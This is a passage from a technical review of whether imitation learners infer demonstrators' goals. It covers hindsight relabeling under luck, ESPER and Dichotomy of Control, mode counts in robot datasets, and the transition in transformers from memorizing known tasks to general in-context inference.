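Relabeling gives the right goal to 80% of attempts, but nearly all of the errors are in attempts that end at B. Of those, 18 in 26, or 69%, aimed at A. A policy trained on these labels and told to reach B copies that mixture, so it aims at A 69% of the time and at B 31% of the time. It reaches B with probability 0.69 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 0.8, or about 38%, compared with 80% for a deliberate attempt. When told to reach A, the same policy succeeds 78% of the time, so nearly all of the drop in success is for B, the rarer goal.

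Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, analyze this problem in general. By Bayes' rule, the relabeled policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s, \text{reach } g) \propto p(\text{reach } g \mid s, a) \sum_{g'} p(g' \mid s)\, \pi_E(a \mid s, g')$$

The sum is the familiar average over all the demonstrators' goals. The factor in front of it gives more weight to actions that tend to lead to $g$. In the example, the average gives aiming at A a probability of 0.9 and aiming at B a probability of 0.1, and the factor multiplies these by 0.2 and 0.8, respectively.

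Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the result is never worse than the average itself, which reaches B 26% of the time here, but that it can be worse than the policies that produced the data. A larger network or more recordings would not help, because the error is in the probabilities that training is supposed to learn. Repeating the procedure can make the result worse. If the imitator made its own attempts, with 90% of its orders for A and 10% for B, and then trained on them after relabeling, its success at B would fall from 38% to 31%.

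The averaging can do harm when demonstrators with different goals pass through the same states but need different actions there. This is also when inferring a goal improves prediction. If the demonstrators visit different states, the averaging does no harm.

However, a wrong guess about the goal doesn't always produce a bad policy. In the corridor, when a right-goer turns left by mistake, relabeling records the goal as leaving by the left exit. That label is false, but turning left is the correct way to reach that exit. A policy told to leave by the left exit would turn left every time, while the left-goers themselves did so only 95% of the time. Relabeling can correct a demonstrator's mistake because the mistake is in the recorded action. A slip happens after the action and leaves no trace in it, so relabeling treats a lucky outcome as if the demonstrator's action had reliably produced it.

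Many training methods outside robotics imitate attempts that succeeded. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives the example of fine-tuning language models on their own reasoning when it led to a correct answer. Bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer then becomes a demonstration too.

### Separating luck from choice

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, identify the outcomes that a policy of this kind can reliably reach. Conditioning on the outcome must not change the probabilities of how the environment responds to each action. "Ends at B" doesn't meet this condition. An attempt that aims at A slips with probability 20%, but every attempt that aimed at A and ended at B slipped. A policy trained on the attempts that ended at B therefore learns as if aiming at A always led to B. Paster and colleagues note that final states often have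 this problem when the environment is random.

Their method, ESPER, replaces the outcome with something that doesn't depend on luck. It has three phases:

1. A network sorts trajectories into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help to predict the demonstrators' actions and penalizes clusters that help a second network to predict the world's next state.
2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster, where the return is the total reward of a trajectory.
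3. A policy learns to imitate actions given this average, instead of the return that the trajectory happened to get.

In the example, the clusters would ideally be the attempts that aimed at A and those that aimed at B. If reaching B counts as a return of 1, the average return is 0.2 in the first cluster and 0.8 in the second. A policy conditioned on an average return of 0.8 aims at B and reaches it 80% of the time.

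Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on games of chance. In a gambling task, one of three actions always pays 1, while the other two pay random amounts and lose money on average. A policy conditioned on actual returns scored −0.02 at best, because some of the wins in its training data were lucky gambles. ESPER scored 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the policy conditioned on actual returns scored 0.57 and ESPER scored 0.81. Training the first policy on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve its score.

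Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, put the same idea into a latent-variable model. An encoder computes a code $z$ from the future of a trajectory, under the constraint

$$I(S_{t+1};\, Z \mid \text{history}, S_t, A_t) = 0$$

with a similar constraint for the reward. Once the demonstrator's action is known, the code may contain no further information about how the world responds to it. A second network estimates the return to expect from each code. In use, the system draws many codes and follows the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that, if the constraints hold exactly and training is perfect, the policy will on average achieve the return predicted for its code.

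They also explain why the penalty in methods like Play-LMP doesn't solve the problem. The penalty doesn't distinguish between the demonstrator's choices and chance, so a weight low enough to keep useful information about the actions also keeps information about chance outcomes. Constraining the plan alone would not be enough in Play-LMP anyway, because the policy also receives the end state directly.

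*Dichotomy of Control* includes a test that resembles the example with A and B. One slot machine pays out 90% of the time, but the demonstrators chose it in only 10% of their attempts. The other pays out 10% of the time, and they chose it in the other 90% of attempts. Both machines therefore produce the same number of wins. A policy that imitates winning attempts picks between them at random and wins half the time, however much data it has. The paper's method learned to choose the better machine every time.

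It is less clear how much luck affects learning from play. Paster and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for learning from recorded data are nearly deterministic, which hides the problem. Lynch and colleagues used a desk in a physics simulation, so their 85.5% result is probably weak evidence about the effect of luck. Neither remedy was tested on play, and Paster and colleagues did not try image goals.

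Both methods recover what demonstrators chose to do, which can still differ from what they wanted, as when a right-goer turns left by mistake.

### Goals that no end state shows

Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that a single goal state can't express an instruction such as "open the drawer slowly". It also can't express other goals that concern the whole movement. Suppose one operator carries a full cup across the desk and tries to keep it level, while another moves an empty cup along the same path and lets it tilt on the way. If the model receives only the cup's position and angle, both recordings end in the same state, so relabeling gives them the same goal.

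Play-LMP's plan could encode the difference between the two movements, but keeping the cup level would be only one of several ways to move it. If half of the operators let the cup tilt, a robot told to move it would sample a plan that tilts it about half of the time, even though keeping it level was part of the first operator's goal. Lynch and colleagues suggest that a user could instead show the robot a complete example, which the recognition network would turn into a plan.

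End states can also specify too much. When an operator has put the block on the shelf, the final state includes the position of the arm, the angle of the gripper and whether the drawer happened to be open. Relabeling makes all of these part of the goal. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, treat an end state as an example of every set of states that contains it. A query $q$, a list of ones and zeros, marks which variables count, and the goal becomes

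$$\mathcal{G}(g, q) = \{\, s' : q \odot s' = q \odot g \,\}$$

which is the set of states that match the end state $g$ on the marked variables. Training pairs each end state with randomly chosen queries, and the user supplies the query when giving the robot a task.

Averaged over five learning methods, success on simulated manipulation tasks rose from 24.5% with complete end states to 55.0% with queries. Training on only the variables that the official task used, which requires knowing the task in advance, gave 60.6%. In simple mazes, where the state is just a position, all three versions scored about 47%.

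Dinyari and colleagues described their robot and desk with 19 numbers, so each end state is compatible with 524,287 different queries. The recording doesn't show which one the operator had in mind. None of these queries can require the cup to stay level on the way, because they describe only the end of the movement.

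## Do real demonstration datasets contain the ambiguity that would create the pressure?

Inferring a goal improves prediction only where demonstrators faced the same situation and acted differently because their goals differed. Two recent studies found few conflicting actions in the standard robotics benchmarks. Roboticists have widely assumed that their datasets are full of such conflicts, and have credited the success of diffusion and flow-matching policies to their ability to represent them.

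### Regression with a better network

Generative policies that beat regression policies usually also had newer network designs. Pan and colleagues used the same design for both, turning a flow-matching network into a regression policy by fixing its noise input at zero and training it to output the recorded action in one step. Across 28 benchmarks, with inputs ranging from exact object positions to images and written instructions, flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks. Those tasks required precision, such as the delicate insertion in Tool-Hang. There was no substantial gap on PushT, which researchers often cite as a source of conflicting demonstrations because the robot can go around the block either way.

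Pan and colleagues then looked for the conflicts directly. They put trained flow policies in states where several actions seemed equally sensible and sampled many actions in each state. In PushT, the robot was on the block's axis of symmetry. In the simulated kitchen, it had several possible first subtasks. In Tool-Hang, it was about to make the insertion, where human demonstrators had paused for varying lengths of time. The samples formed a single cluster in every case, and in PushT they all went around the same side of the block.

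If a policy's samples contained distinct options, averaging them should produce bad actions, like steering into a tree that could be passed on either side. But replacing each action with the mean of 64 samples lowered success only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 on PushT, from 0.99 to 0.97 on the kitchen task and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang.

Both of these tests examine trained policies, so they would give the same result if the demonstrations did conflict but the policy had dropped one of the options. Another test changed the data by using a trained flow policy, with its noise fixed at zero, to generate new demonstrations in which the same state always led to the same action. Retraining on these demonstrations lowered flow matching's success rate from 78% to 72% and raised regression's from 58% to 64%. Flow matching still led by 8 percentage points when there were no conflicts to represent,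 so part of its original advantage must have another source. But its lead had been 20 points, so hidden conflicts may explain some of that advantage.

Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the combination of adding noise during training and computing the action in several supervised steps. A two-step policy with both features, but only one output per observation, averaged 92.7% on four parts of LIBERO, compared with 92.5% for flow matching and 90.6% for regression.

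### Different choices in different observations

The kitchen demonstrators completed their subtasks in different orders, so the recordings do contain choices. But when Pan and colleagues ran each policy 1,000 times, regression produced about as wide a range of orders as flow matching. A regression policy gives only one output for each observation, so the variety must have come from small differences between observations.

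They attribute this to sparse demonstrations. Two recordings rarely pass through nearly the same observation, so a network seldom has to fit two conflicting actions to one input. It can learn a steep function that switches from one option to the other as the observation changes slightly. In one common version of the kitchen benchmark, the state has 30 numbers. Dividing each into "high" and "low" gives more than a billion combinations, but the dataset has only 566 demonstrations.

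Sparse data can therefore remove the training pressure to infer a goal, even where inferring it would help predict new demonstrators. Suppose each person in the corridor stood at a slightly different distance from the wall before turning. A large network could memorize which turn went with each distance and bring its training loss close to zero without using the lean. This would fail on new people, because the distance has nothing to do with the goal.

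Recording several actions for the same observation would expose the conflict. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) builds synthetic datasets of this kind but notes that, at a fixed size, they cover fewer observations. With five actions per observation, 1,000 samples cover only 200 observations.

### Counting the modes

Datres and colleagues measured the demonstrations instead of the policies. Their estimator starts from one recorded state:

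1. Find similar states in other demonstrations of the same task or instruction, taking at most one from each demonstration.
2. Take the next 10 or 30 actions after each of these states and compress each sequence to two numbers.
3. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the states and compressed actions together, then calculate the distribution of actions it predicts at the original state. This step corrects for differences in action that arise only because the neighboring states are not quite the same.
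4. Draw 4,096 samples from that distribution, move each one uphill to a peak, and count the peaks that attract at least 2.5% of the samples.

On the four navigation tasks, which have 2, 4, 16 and 16 modes, the estimates were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. The robot estimates below are averages over states from across each dataset. Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| Dataset | Modes, next 10 actions | Modes, next 30 actions | Uncertainty about the mode, next 30 actions (bits) |
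|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 1.07 | 1.01 | 0.004 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.02 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.04 |
| Block pushing | 1.14 | 1.16 | 0.10 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 | 0.15 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 | 0.76 |

The last column gives an upper bound on how much knowing the goal could help an imitator, because the goal can't remove more uncertainty about the mode than there is. In the kitchen, knowing the goal could remove at most 0.15 bits on average, compared with the one bit of uncertainty at the corridor's turn.

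Tissue grasping is the exception because Datres and colleagues designed it to be ambiguous. A surgical robot has to grasp bowel tissue in a model abdomen without touching a sensitive region, and it can do so on either side of that region. The 90 demonstrations are split evenly between the two sides.

Sparse data affects these estimates too. When Datres and colleagues narrowed their definition of a similar state, the kitchen's 30-action estimate fell from 1.23 to exactly 1. An estimate of 1 can mean that the demonstrators agreed, or that too few of them reached similar states to reveal a disagreement.

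### When the instruction settles the action

The estimator compares only demonstrations with the same instruction, so LIBERO's value measures the ambiguity that remains after the robot has been told its task. The tasks do conflict with each other, which is why the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions usually failed where several tasks share a scene. Deleting the instructions from those recordings would make the task a hidden goal, which a demonstrator's earlier movements could help reveal. This low value therefore implies little pressure to infer the goal when an imitator receives the instruction, but it doesn't imply the same when the instruction is missing.

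In many datasets, the scene determines the action even without an instruction. Lian and colleagues attribute this to operators repeating one task in a fixed setting when they collect robot data. On 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, their policy succeeded 44.6% of the time without instructions and 47.8% with them. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) assumes that the image nearly determines the instruction for most frames in most datasets of this type. If a drawer is visible, for example, the task probably involves opening or closing it.

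*CAST* (2025) tries to restore the ambiguity by pairing the same observation with various alternative instructions. The observation then no longer determines the instruction, so training puts more pressure on a policy to use the instruction. Recording people with different goals in the same scene would similarly put more pressure on an imitator to use their earlier behavior.

### Success without inference

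Datres and colleagues ran each policy 20 times on the real robot in the tissue-grasping task. Three of the policies were conditional autoencoders that differed in how training matched their codes to the prior.

| Policy | Successful trials | Variation in the side chosen (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Flow matching | 19 of 20 | 1.00 |
| Autoencoder with KL penalty | 17 of 20 | 0.88 |
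| Autoencoder with MMD matching | 13 of 20 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder with Sinkhorn matching | 17 of 20 | 0 |

Regression averaged the two approaches and went into the sensitive region every time. The Sinkhorn autoencoder collapsed to one side but succeeded in 85% of trials. The MMD autoencoder used both sides almost equally and succeeded in 65%. With 20 trials each, that difference could be due to chance, but the Sinkhorn result shows that a policy can do well without reproducing both approaches.

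Success is a poor test of goal inference here because the task accepts either side. If each trial instead had one correct side, chosen at random and hidden from the policy, either policy would choose it only half the time. At the same level of skill, the collapsed policy would then succeed in about 43% of trials and flow matching in about 48%.

Every tissue demonstration had the same goal, a safe grasp, and the sides were two ways of achieving it. The most ambiguous dataset in the study would therefore, at most, give an imitator practice at inferring the approach, not the goal.

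Varied behavior is also weak evidence. In Datres and colleagues' kitchen tests, regression completed more varied sequences of subtasks than flow matching did, with an entropy of 3.4 bits compared with 3.1. A better test would compare the imitator's prediction with what a particular demonstrator was trying to do, and check whether the prediction changes when the demonstrator's earlier behavior changes.

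### Rare decisions

Goals can matter even when the average number of modes is close to one. Suppose that in recordings of 200 actions, only the turn at the end of a corridor depends on the goal. With a window of 10 actions, the estimator could find two modes only in the 10 states from which the window includes the turn. The average would then be at most 1.05, even though every recording contains a choice that reveals the goal. Meta-World and LIBERO have averages in this range. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity may be concentrated at the start of a task or where paths branch.

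The estimate also depends on the length of the window. On tissue grasping, it rose from 1.47 to 2.27 when the window grew from 10 to 30 actions. If two goals require the same next 30 actions and diverge only later, the estimator counts one mode.

Some advocates of generative policies accept that most of a task offers no choice of action, but argue that the exceptions matter. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) cites Pan and colleagues' findings and proposes a policy that starts from the robot's recent actions and adds random noise only where demonstrations with similar past actions diverged. On four real-robot tasks, the policy improved average success by 16.67% over ordinary flow matching and cut the delay in computing an action by 83%.

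Jia and colleagues selected real tasks that offered a choice, such as grasping a cup by the handle or the rim, or picking up either a daikon or a carrot. Their policy treats both kinds of choice alike, although the two grasps are ways to lift the same cup and the choice of vegetable could reflect different goals.

*MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also estimates ambiguity state by state, using demonstrations with labeled modes. It compares states with similar observations and past actions, and measures how much the next actions differ between modes relative to the variation within each mode. The estimate peaks where behaviors branch and falls once the robot has committed to one.

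This measures the ambiguity that remains when the history is known, whereas Datres and colleagues' count depends on the current state alone. The pressure to use the history comes from the difference between the two. If ambiguity stays high at a branching point despite the history, the choice there may be one that nobody could have predicted, in which case trying to infer a goal would not lower the loss.

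### Large collections of real recordings

Datres and colleagues leave large real-robot datasets to future work, along with the problem of counting modes from visual features alone. The closest available evidence comes from Lian and colleagues, who trained policies on two large real-robot datasets, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The action loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them.

The first of these losses is more than 60% higher than the second, so the instructions probably carried information that the images lacked. Lian and colleagues instead call the losses comparable and take them as a sign that images can replace instructions even in diverse data. The losses are flow-matching errors, which don't translate directly into bits, and comparing them doesn't show how much of the missing information a demonstrator's earlier actions could have supplied. A modest gap in training loss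 can also accompany a large difference in behavior. In a simulator that looked different from the training scenes, the policy without instructions succeeded almost 0% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary policy.

Large datasets also contain plenty of variation unrelated to goals. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million real trajectories from one type of robot. They found that operators performing the same task differed in path and speed. They regard the different paths as useful strategies and the different speeds as noise. A method that removed the variation in speed improved performance by 15%, as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data.

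As with the driver who keeps braking, an imitator could lower its loss by recognizing a slow operator from the history, without learning anything about what the operator wanted.

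## Does a wide range of goals teach inference or a list of known goals?

Even where an imitator can lower its loss by inferring goals from demonstrators' earlier movements, it matters which goals it considers.

A list-based predictor assigns probability only to goals pursued in the training trajectories. A general predictor also assigns probability to every other goal of the same kind. Both are versions of the Bayesian mixture described earlier, and they differ only in the prior, $p(g)$.

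### A goal missing from the list

A demonstrator starts in the middle of a large square grid and heads for one of the four corners. At each step, it is equally likely to move horizontally or vertically. It moves toward its corner with probability 0.9 and away from it otherwise. In the recordings, a third of demonstrators head for the top left, a third for the top right, a third for the bottom left, and none for the bottom right.

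The list-based predictor starts with a probability of 1/3 for each recorded corner, and the general predictor starts with 1/4 for each of the four corners. A new demonstrator heads for the bottom right corner, moving right and down equally often.

| Corner | List, after 2 moves | General, after 2 moves | List, after 6 moves | General, after 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
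| Top right | 47% | 9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Bottom left | 47% | 9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Bottom right (unseen) | 0% | 81% | 0% | 99.7% |

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed moves, so a goal with a prior probability of zero stays at zero. After six moves, the list-based predictor is split between the top right, which explains the moves to the right, and the bottom left, which explains the moves down. It gives each of the four next moves a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 2 bits, while the general predictor's expected loss is about 1.5 bits.

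More evidence can make the list-based predictor worse. If the demonstrator happens to make a few more moves right than down, the predictor assigns a high probability to the top right corner being the goal, and its expected loss rises to as much as 2.7 bits, which is worse than a uniform guess.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that an ideal predictor's beliefs concentrate on the true task as it sees more examples, if the prior gives that task a positive density.

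### Why the loss favors the list

On the recorded goals, the list-based predictor has the lowest possible expected loss, because its prior matches the frequencies that produced the data. But its advantage is limited. If the recordings cover $M$ equally common goals out of $G$ possible ones, the general predictor gives any trajectory $\tau$ the probability

$$p_{\text{general}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{\text{all } g} p(\tau \mid g) \;\ge\; \frac{M}{G}\, p_{\text{list}}(\tau)$$

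Its extra loss is therefore at most $\log_2(G/M)$ bits for the whole recording, however long the recording is. With three corners out of four, the limit is 0.42 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per move in a recording of 50 moves.

The difference is small, but it favors the list whenever the two predictors disagree. If a trained imitator can infer goals that nobody demonstrated, the cause must be something other than the training loss.

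A network might learn the general predictor because it is simpler. The general predictor can keep two separate tallies, moves right minus moves left and moves down minus moves up, because when all four corners are equally likely, knowing whether the goal is on the left or right doesn't help predict whether it is at the top or bottom. The list-based predictor has to combine the tallies to exclude the bottom right corner. A network that learned the simpler computation would recognize that corner as a goal even though no demonstration went there. Shai and colleagues' networks first learned a compact but slightly wrong version of their data, which suggests that this can happen.

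### Counting tasks in regression

Researchers have tested the two predictors mostly on problems where they can calculate both exactly. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) replaced the hidden goal with a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. Each training sequence contained up to 16 inputs $\mathbf{x}$ with outputs $y = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$ plus noise, and a transformer had to predict each output from the earlier pairs. Learning a task from examples in the input, without changing the network's weights, is called in-context learning.

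Training used a fixed set of $M$ vectors, drawn at the start from a bell curve. The list-based predictor estimates the hidden vector as a weighted average of these:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,\mathbf{w}_i}{\sum_i r_i}, \qquad r_i = e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $E_i$ is the sum of the squared errors of training vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Training vectors that fit the examples better therefore get more weight. The general predictor is ridge regression, which fits a new vector to the examples while keeping its entries small.

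With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the list-based predictor. It was nearly optimal on the training vectors and poor on new ones. With more vectors, its errors moved toward those of ridge regression. To find where the behavior changed qualitatively, Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences per vector. The extra data moved the transformer away from ridge regression just below a threshold, which lay somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, and closer to ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the transformer therefore had a higher training loss than the list-based predictor would have had.

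At the threshold, the list-based predictor still performed much worse than ridge regression on new vectors, so these results can't be explained by a list so dense that something on it is always close to a new task. Raventós and colleagues also tried a blurred list, in which each training vector became a small bell curve of the best possible width. The transformer beat that too, so it was doing more than remembering the list imprecisely.

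The pattern was the same for vectors midway between two training vectors. With 32 training vectors, the transformer did no better on them than the list-based predictor. With 1,024 it did better than that predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. Doubling the length of the vectors roughly doubled the threshold, whereas the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with length.

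*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) examines the prior more directly by sampling from a transformer's predictions to recover the distribution of tasks they imply. As the number of training tasks grew, this distribution moved from the training list toward the full population the tasks were drawn from.

### Complexity against loss

The trade-off between loss and complexity that Wurgaft and colleagues proposed can explain this change. They tested it on the same kind of regression, a classification task, and a task called balls and urns. In balls and urns, each sequence is a series of random draws from one urn, and the network predicts the next ball. The list-based predictor works out which of the training urns is in use, and the general predictor counts the balls drawn so far. In all three settings, the transformers mostly behaved much like one of these two predictors or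 a blend of them.

The weight on each predictor after $N$ training steps follows from

$$\log \frac{P(\text{list})}{P(\text{general})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{list}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{general}}^{\beta}\big)$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the list-based predictor's training loss is, and each $K$ stands for the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate these lengths by compressing the code and the data each predictor needs. They fit $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformers' predictions.

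Early in training, $N$ is small and the complexity term dominates, which favors the general predictor. The loss term grows with training, so the network can later switch to the list of known goals. It may therefore handle new tasks well for a while and then lose that ability. Adding tasks lengthens the list and usually shrinks its advantage in loss. Both changes delay the switch, and in their experiments the delay grew faster than the number of tasks.

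This account depends on fitted parameters and an indirect measure of complexity. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, avoid both for a task equivalent to balls and urns, in which each document consists of random symbols from one of $D$ topics. If there are $V$ possible symbols, the list-based predictor has to learn $D(V-1)$ numbers. After $n$ training symbols, the best possible learner still has an average extra loss of about

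$$\frac{D(V-1)}{2n} \text{ nats per symbol}$$

compared with a predictor that knows every topic. The general predictor, by contrast, only has to count symbols and add one to each count, and the data needed to learn this rule doesn't depend on $D$. With enough topics, a network therefore learns to count long before it could have learned the list.

Their transformers matched these predictions without any fitted parameters. With 512 topics and 32 symbols, adding training data at first lowered a transformer's loss on both training topics and new ones. Adding more kept lowering the loss on training topics but raised it on new ones. A transformer trained on only 32 topics, with 64 symbols, did worse than a uniform guess on a new topic, much like the list-based predictor that became confident in the wrong corner.

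### Circuits for recognizing and for counting

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) identified the parts of a network that carry out each strategy. They trained two-layer transformers on random sequences, each generated by one of a fixed set of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one.

The general strategy used an induction head to look up what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The list-based strategy used a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It encodes every pair of neighboring states, averages the codes over the sequence, and uses the average, called a task vector, to retrieve the matching chain. When the researchers replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network predicted the next state according to the second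 chain.

They found two thresholds, one of them at about 94 chains. Below it, the network learned to recognize chains and never formed an induction head. Near it, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either learned to recognize chains or formed an induction head, with few in between. This threshold depends on which circuit the network learns faster. Slowing down the learning of the induction head, without changing what the network could represent, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up recognition, by giving the network the identity of the chain, raised it about tenfold. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had already attributed such a transition to learning speed instead of limited capacity.

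With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the network formed an induction head first and switched to the list later. Gibson and colleagues expect that above 7,000 it would never switch, because the recognition circuit can't store and retrieve that many chains. They extrapolated this limit from how the time to switch grew and didn't observe it directly. A separate estimate, from the share of chains memorized, gave about 5,000.

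Finding a task vector doesn't prove that a network relies on a list. In a simplified model, the recognition circuit also learned to generalize when the task vector was large enough and the training chains were diverse enough. A single network can use both strategies. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found that on familiar tasks, a network's internal state was close to a weighted average of task vectors, with weights that approximated Bayesian probabilities. On new tasks, the network used a nearly perpendicular set of directions, which appeared only when there were enough training tasks.

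### What moves the threshold

Larger models can need more tasks before they generalize, because they can store a longer list. The threshold for Raventós and colleagues' smaller transformer was between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors, far below the larger model's. Making the small model wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the large one had no effect. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks relied more on the list. In Gibson and colleagues' simplified model, removing one layer from the part that retrieves chains cut the capacity limit by a factor of ten. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' experiments but worsened performance.

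With few tasks, more training makes a network rely more on a list of known goals. Researchers disagree about what happens with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller model four times as long and saw no change in its threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward the list even with many tasks, and Cagnetta and Christensen argue that a sufficiently expressive, well-trained model must eventually rely on the list, given unlimited data. A capacity limit like the one Gibson and colleagues estimate would reconcile these views, since a model that can't hold the list can't converge to using it. For a model that can hold the list, the threshold may only reflect which strategy the model has reached when training stops.

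Below Raventós and colleagues' threshold, training on more sequences for the same vectors worsened performance on new vectors. If imitators behave the same way, more demonstrations of the same few goals would make them rely more on a list of known goals, and demonstrations of new goals would make them rely on it less.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) compares transformers that each trained on 256 regression tasks, with task sets that differed in kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. All of the transformers approached the general solution first, but the kurtosis determined when they began to memorize.

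### Many tasks in a narrow range

A training set can contain many tasks that are all very similar. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) therefore varies the number of tasks separately from their range. It treats each regression task as a direction and chooses training tasks within a set angle of a central direction, so an angle of 180 degrees covers every direction. The study used 480 models, trained with 4 to 2,048 tasks and angles from 15 to 180 degrees.

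Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range did well on new tasks within that range and poorly outside it. Models did well on tasks almost opposite the central direction only when the training range reached about 120 degrees. Changing the number of layers did not change that angle. In the floor example, a thousand goals near the top left corner might teach an imitator to infer any goal near that corner, but not one at the bottom right.

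However, a model can sometimes generalize to tasks outside its training range. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that tasks occupy. It proves for a simplified model that diversity can allow generalization to regions where the training distribution has zero density, and experiments with GPT-2-style transformers agreed. An ideal predictor that chooses from a list of known tasks can't infer a task with zero prior probability, but a trained network doesn't have to work that way.

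Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculated the cost of a mismatch for a simplified transformer with linear attention. The part of its error that depends on how training and test tasks line up is

$$e_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K}\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $C_{\text{test}}$ describes how much the test tasks vary in each direction. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ comes from the training tasks and is largest in the directions in which they vary least. Error is therefore high when new tasks differ mainly in ways that the training tasks did not. In an ordinary two-layer transformer, this measure ranked test sets by difficulty almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

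Adding more training tasks of the same kind could increase the error when they were poorly aligned with the test tasks. With few training tasks, training on a more concentrated set than the one used for testing could work better, because the model could learn a few important directions well but had too few tasks to learn many.

### Experiments with goals

All of these results come from regression, classification and simple random sequences, where nobody is pursuing a goal. Their tasks also come from a clearly defined population, such as all vectors drawn from a normal distribution, so "every goal of the same kind" has an exact meaning. No formula defines the set of things a person in a kitchen might want, and a network could generalize from recorded goals to a different population than its designers intended.

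*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) provides the closest thing to a threshold for goals. An agent has to find a key and then a door on a 9-by-9 grid. Each can be in any of the 81 squares, which makes 6,561 tasks. A transformer learned to imitate the actions of reinforcement learning agents over their whole training, from early failures to later success. The researchers then tested it on tasks it had not seen.

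| Training tasks | Improvement over 300 attempts at new tasks |
|---|---|
| 1, 9 or 18 | None |
| 37, 75 or 151 | Some, but poor performance overall |
| 1,212 or 2,424 | Best results |

The best results thus came from training on about 18% and 37% of all possible tasks. But the transformer's input included rewards, so it could find the key and the door by trying squares until one gave a reward. This tests whether it learned to search for a goal, not whether it can infer one from someone else's movements. A transformer trained only on recordings of agents that had finished learning improved only slightly on this grid, because those recordings contained no searching.

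In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on expert demonstrations of dungeon games from the MiniHack collection, then gave them one demonstration of an unseen game and let them play it. Average scores on five unseen games rose as the number of training games increased from one to eight, then leveled off. Scores without a demonstration rose too, so part of the gain came from better general play rather than from the demonstration. The games differed in their maps and rules as well as their goals, so the leveling off at eight games doesn't show how many different goals are needed.

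Varied goals can also help when the policy receives the goal as an input. In *Less Is More* (2026), a study of robot navigation, training on five missions with varied goals worked about as well as training on 41 missions with a narrower range of goals. The policy was always given its destination, so the result is about learning to reach goals rather than infer them.

None of these three studies compares its policy, on the same goals, with both a predictor that chooses from a list of known goals and one that can infer new goals. A policy that fails on a new goal may have mistaken it for a familiar one, or it may have inferred the goal correctly but lacked the skill to reach it. The number of demonstrated goals at which an imitator starts to infer new ones is therefore unknown.

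## Can an imitator infer a new demonstrator's goal from a few examples?

An imitator can also receive recordings of a demonstrator's earlier behavior. Suppose each person in the corridor always leaves by the same exit. The lowest possible loss at the turn is 0.58 bits when the imitator sees only the lean on the current trip. It falls to 0.34 bits when the imitator also has a recording of the lean and turn from one earlier trip by the same person, which is close to the 0.29 bits that remain when the goal is known.

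This works only if the recordings come grouped by person. Grouping is a weak label because it indicates that two trips share a goal, but not which one. If people picked a new exit every day, grouping by person would help predict their walking speed but not their turn. So what an imitator can infer from earlier examples depends on what stays the same within a group.

### Predicting strangers on a grid

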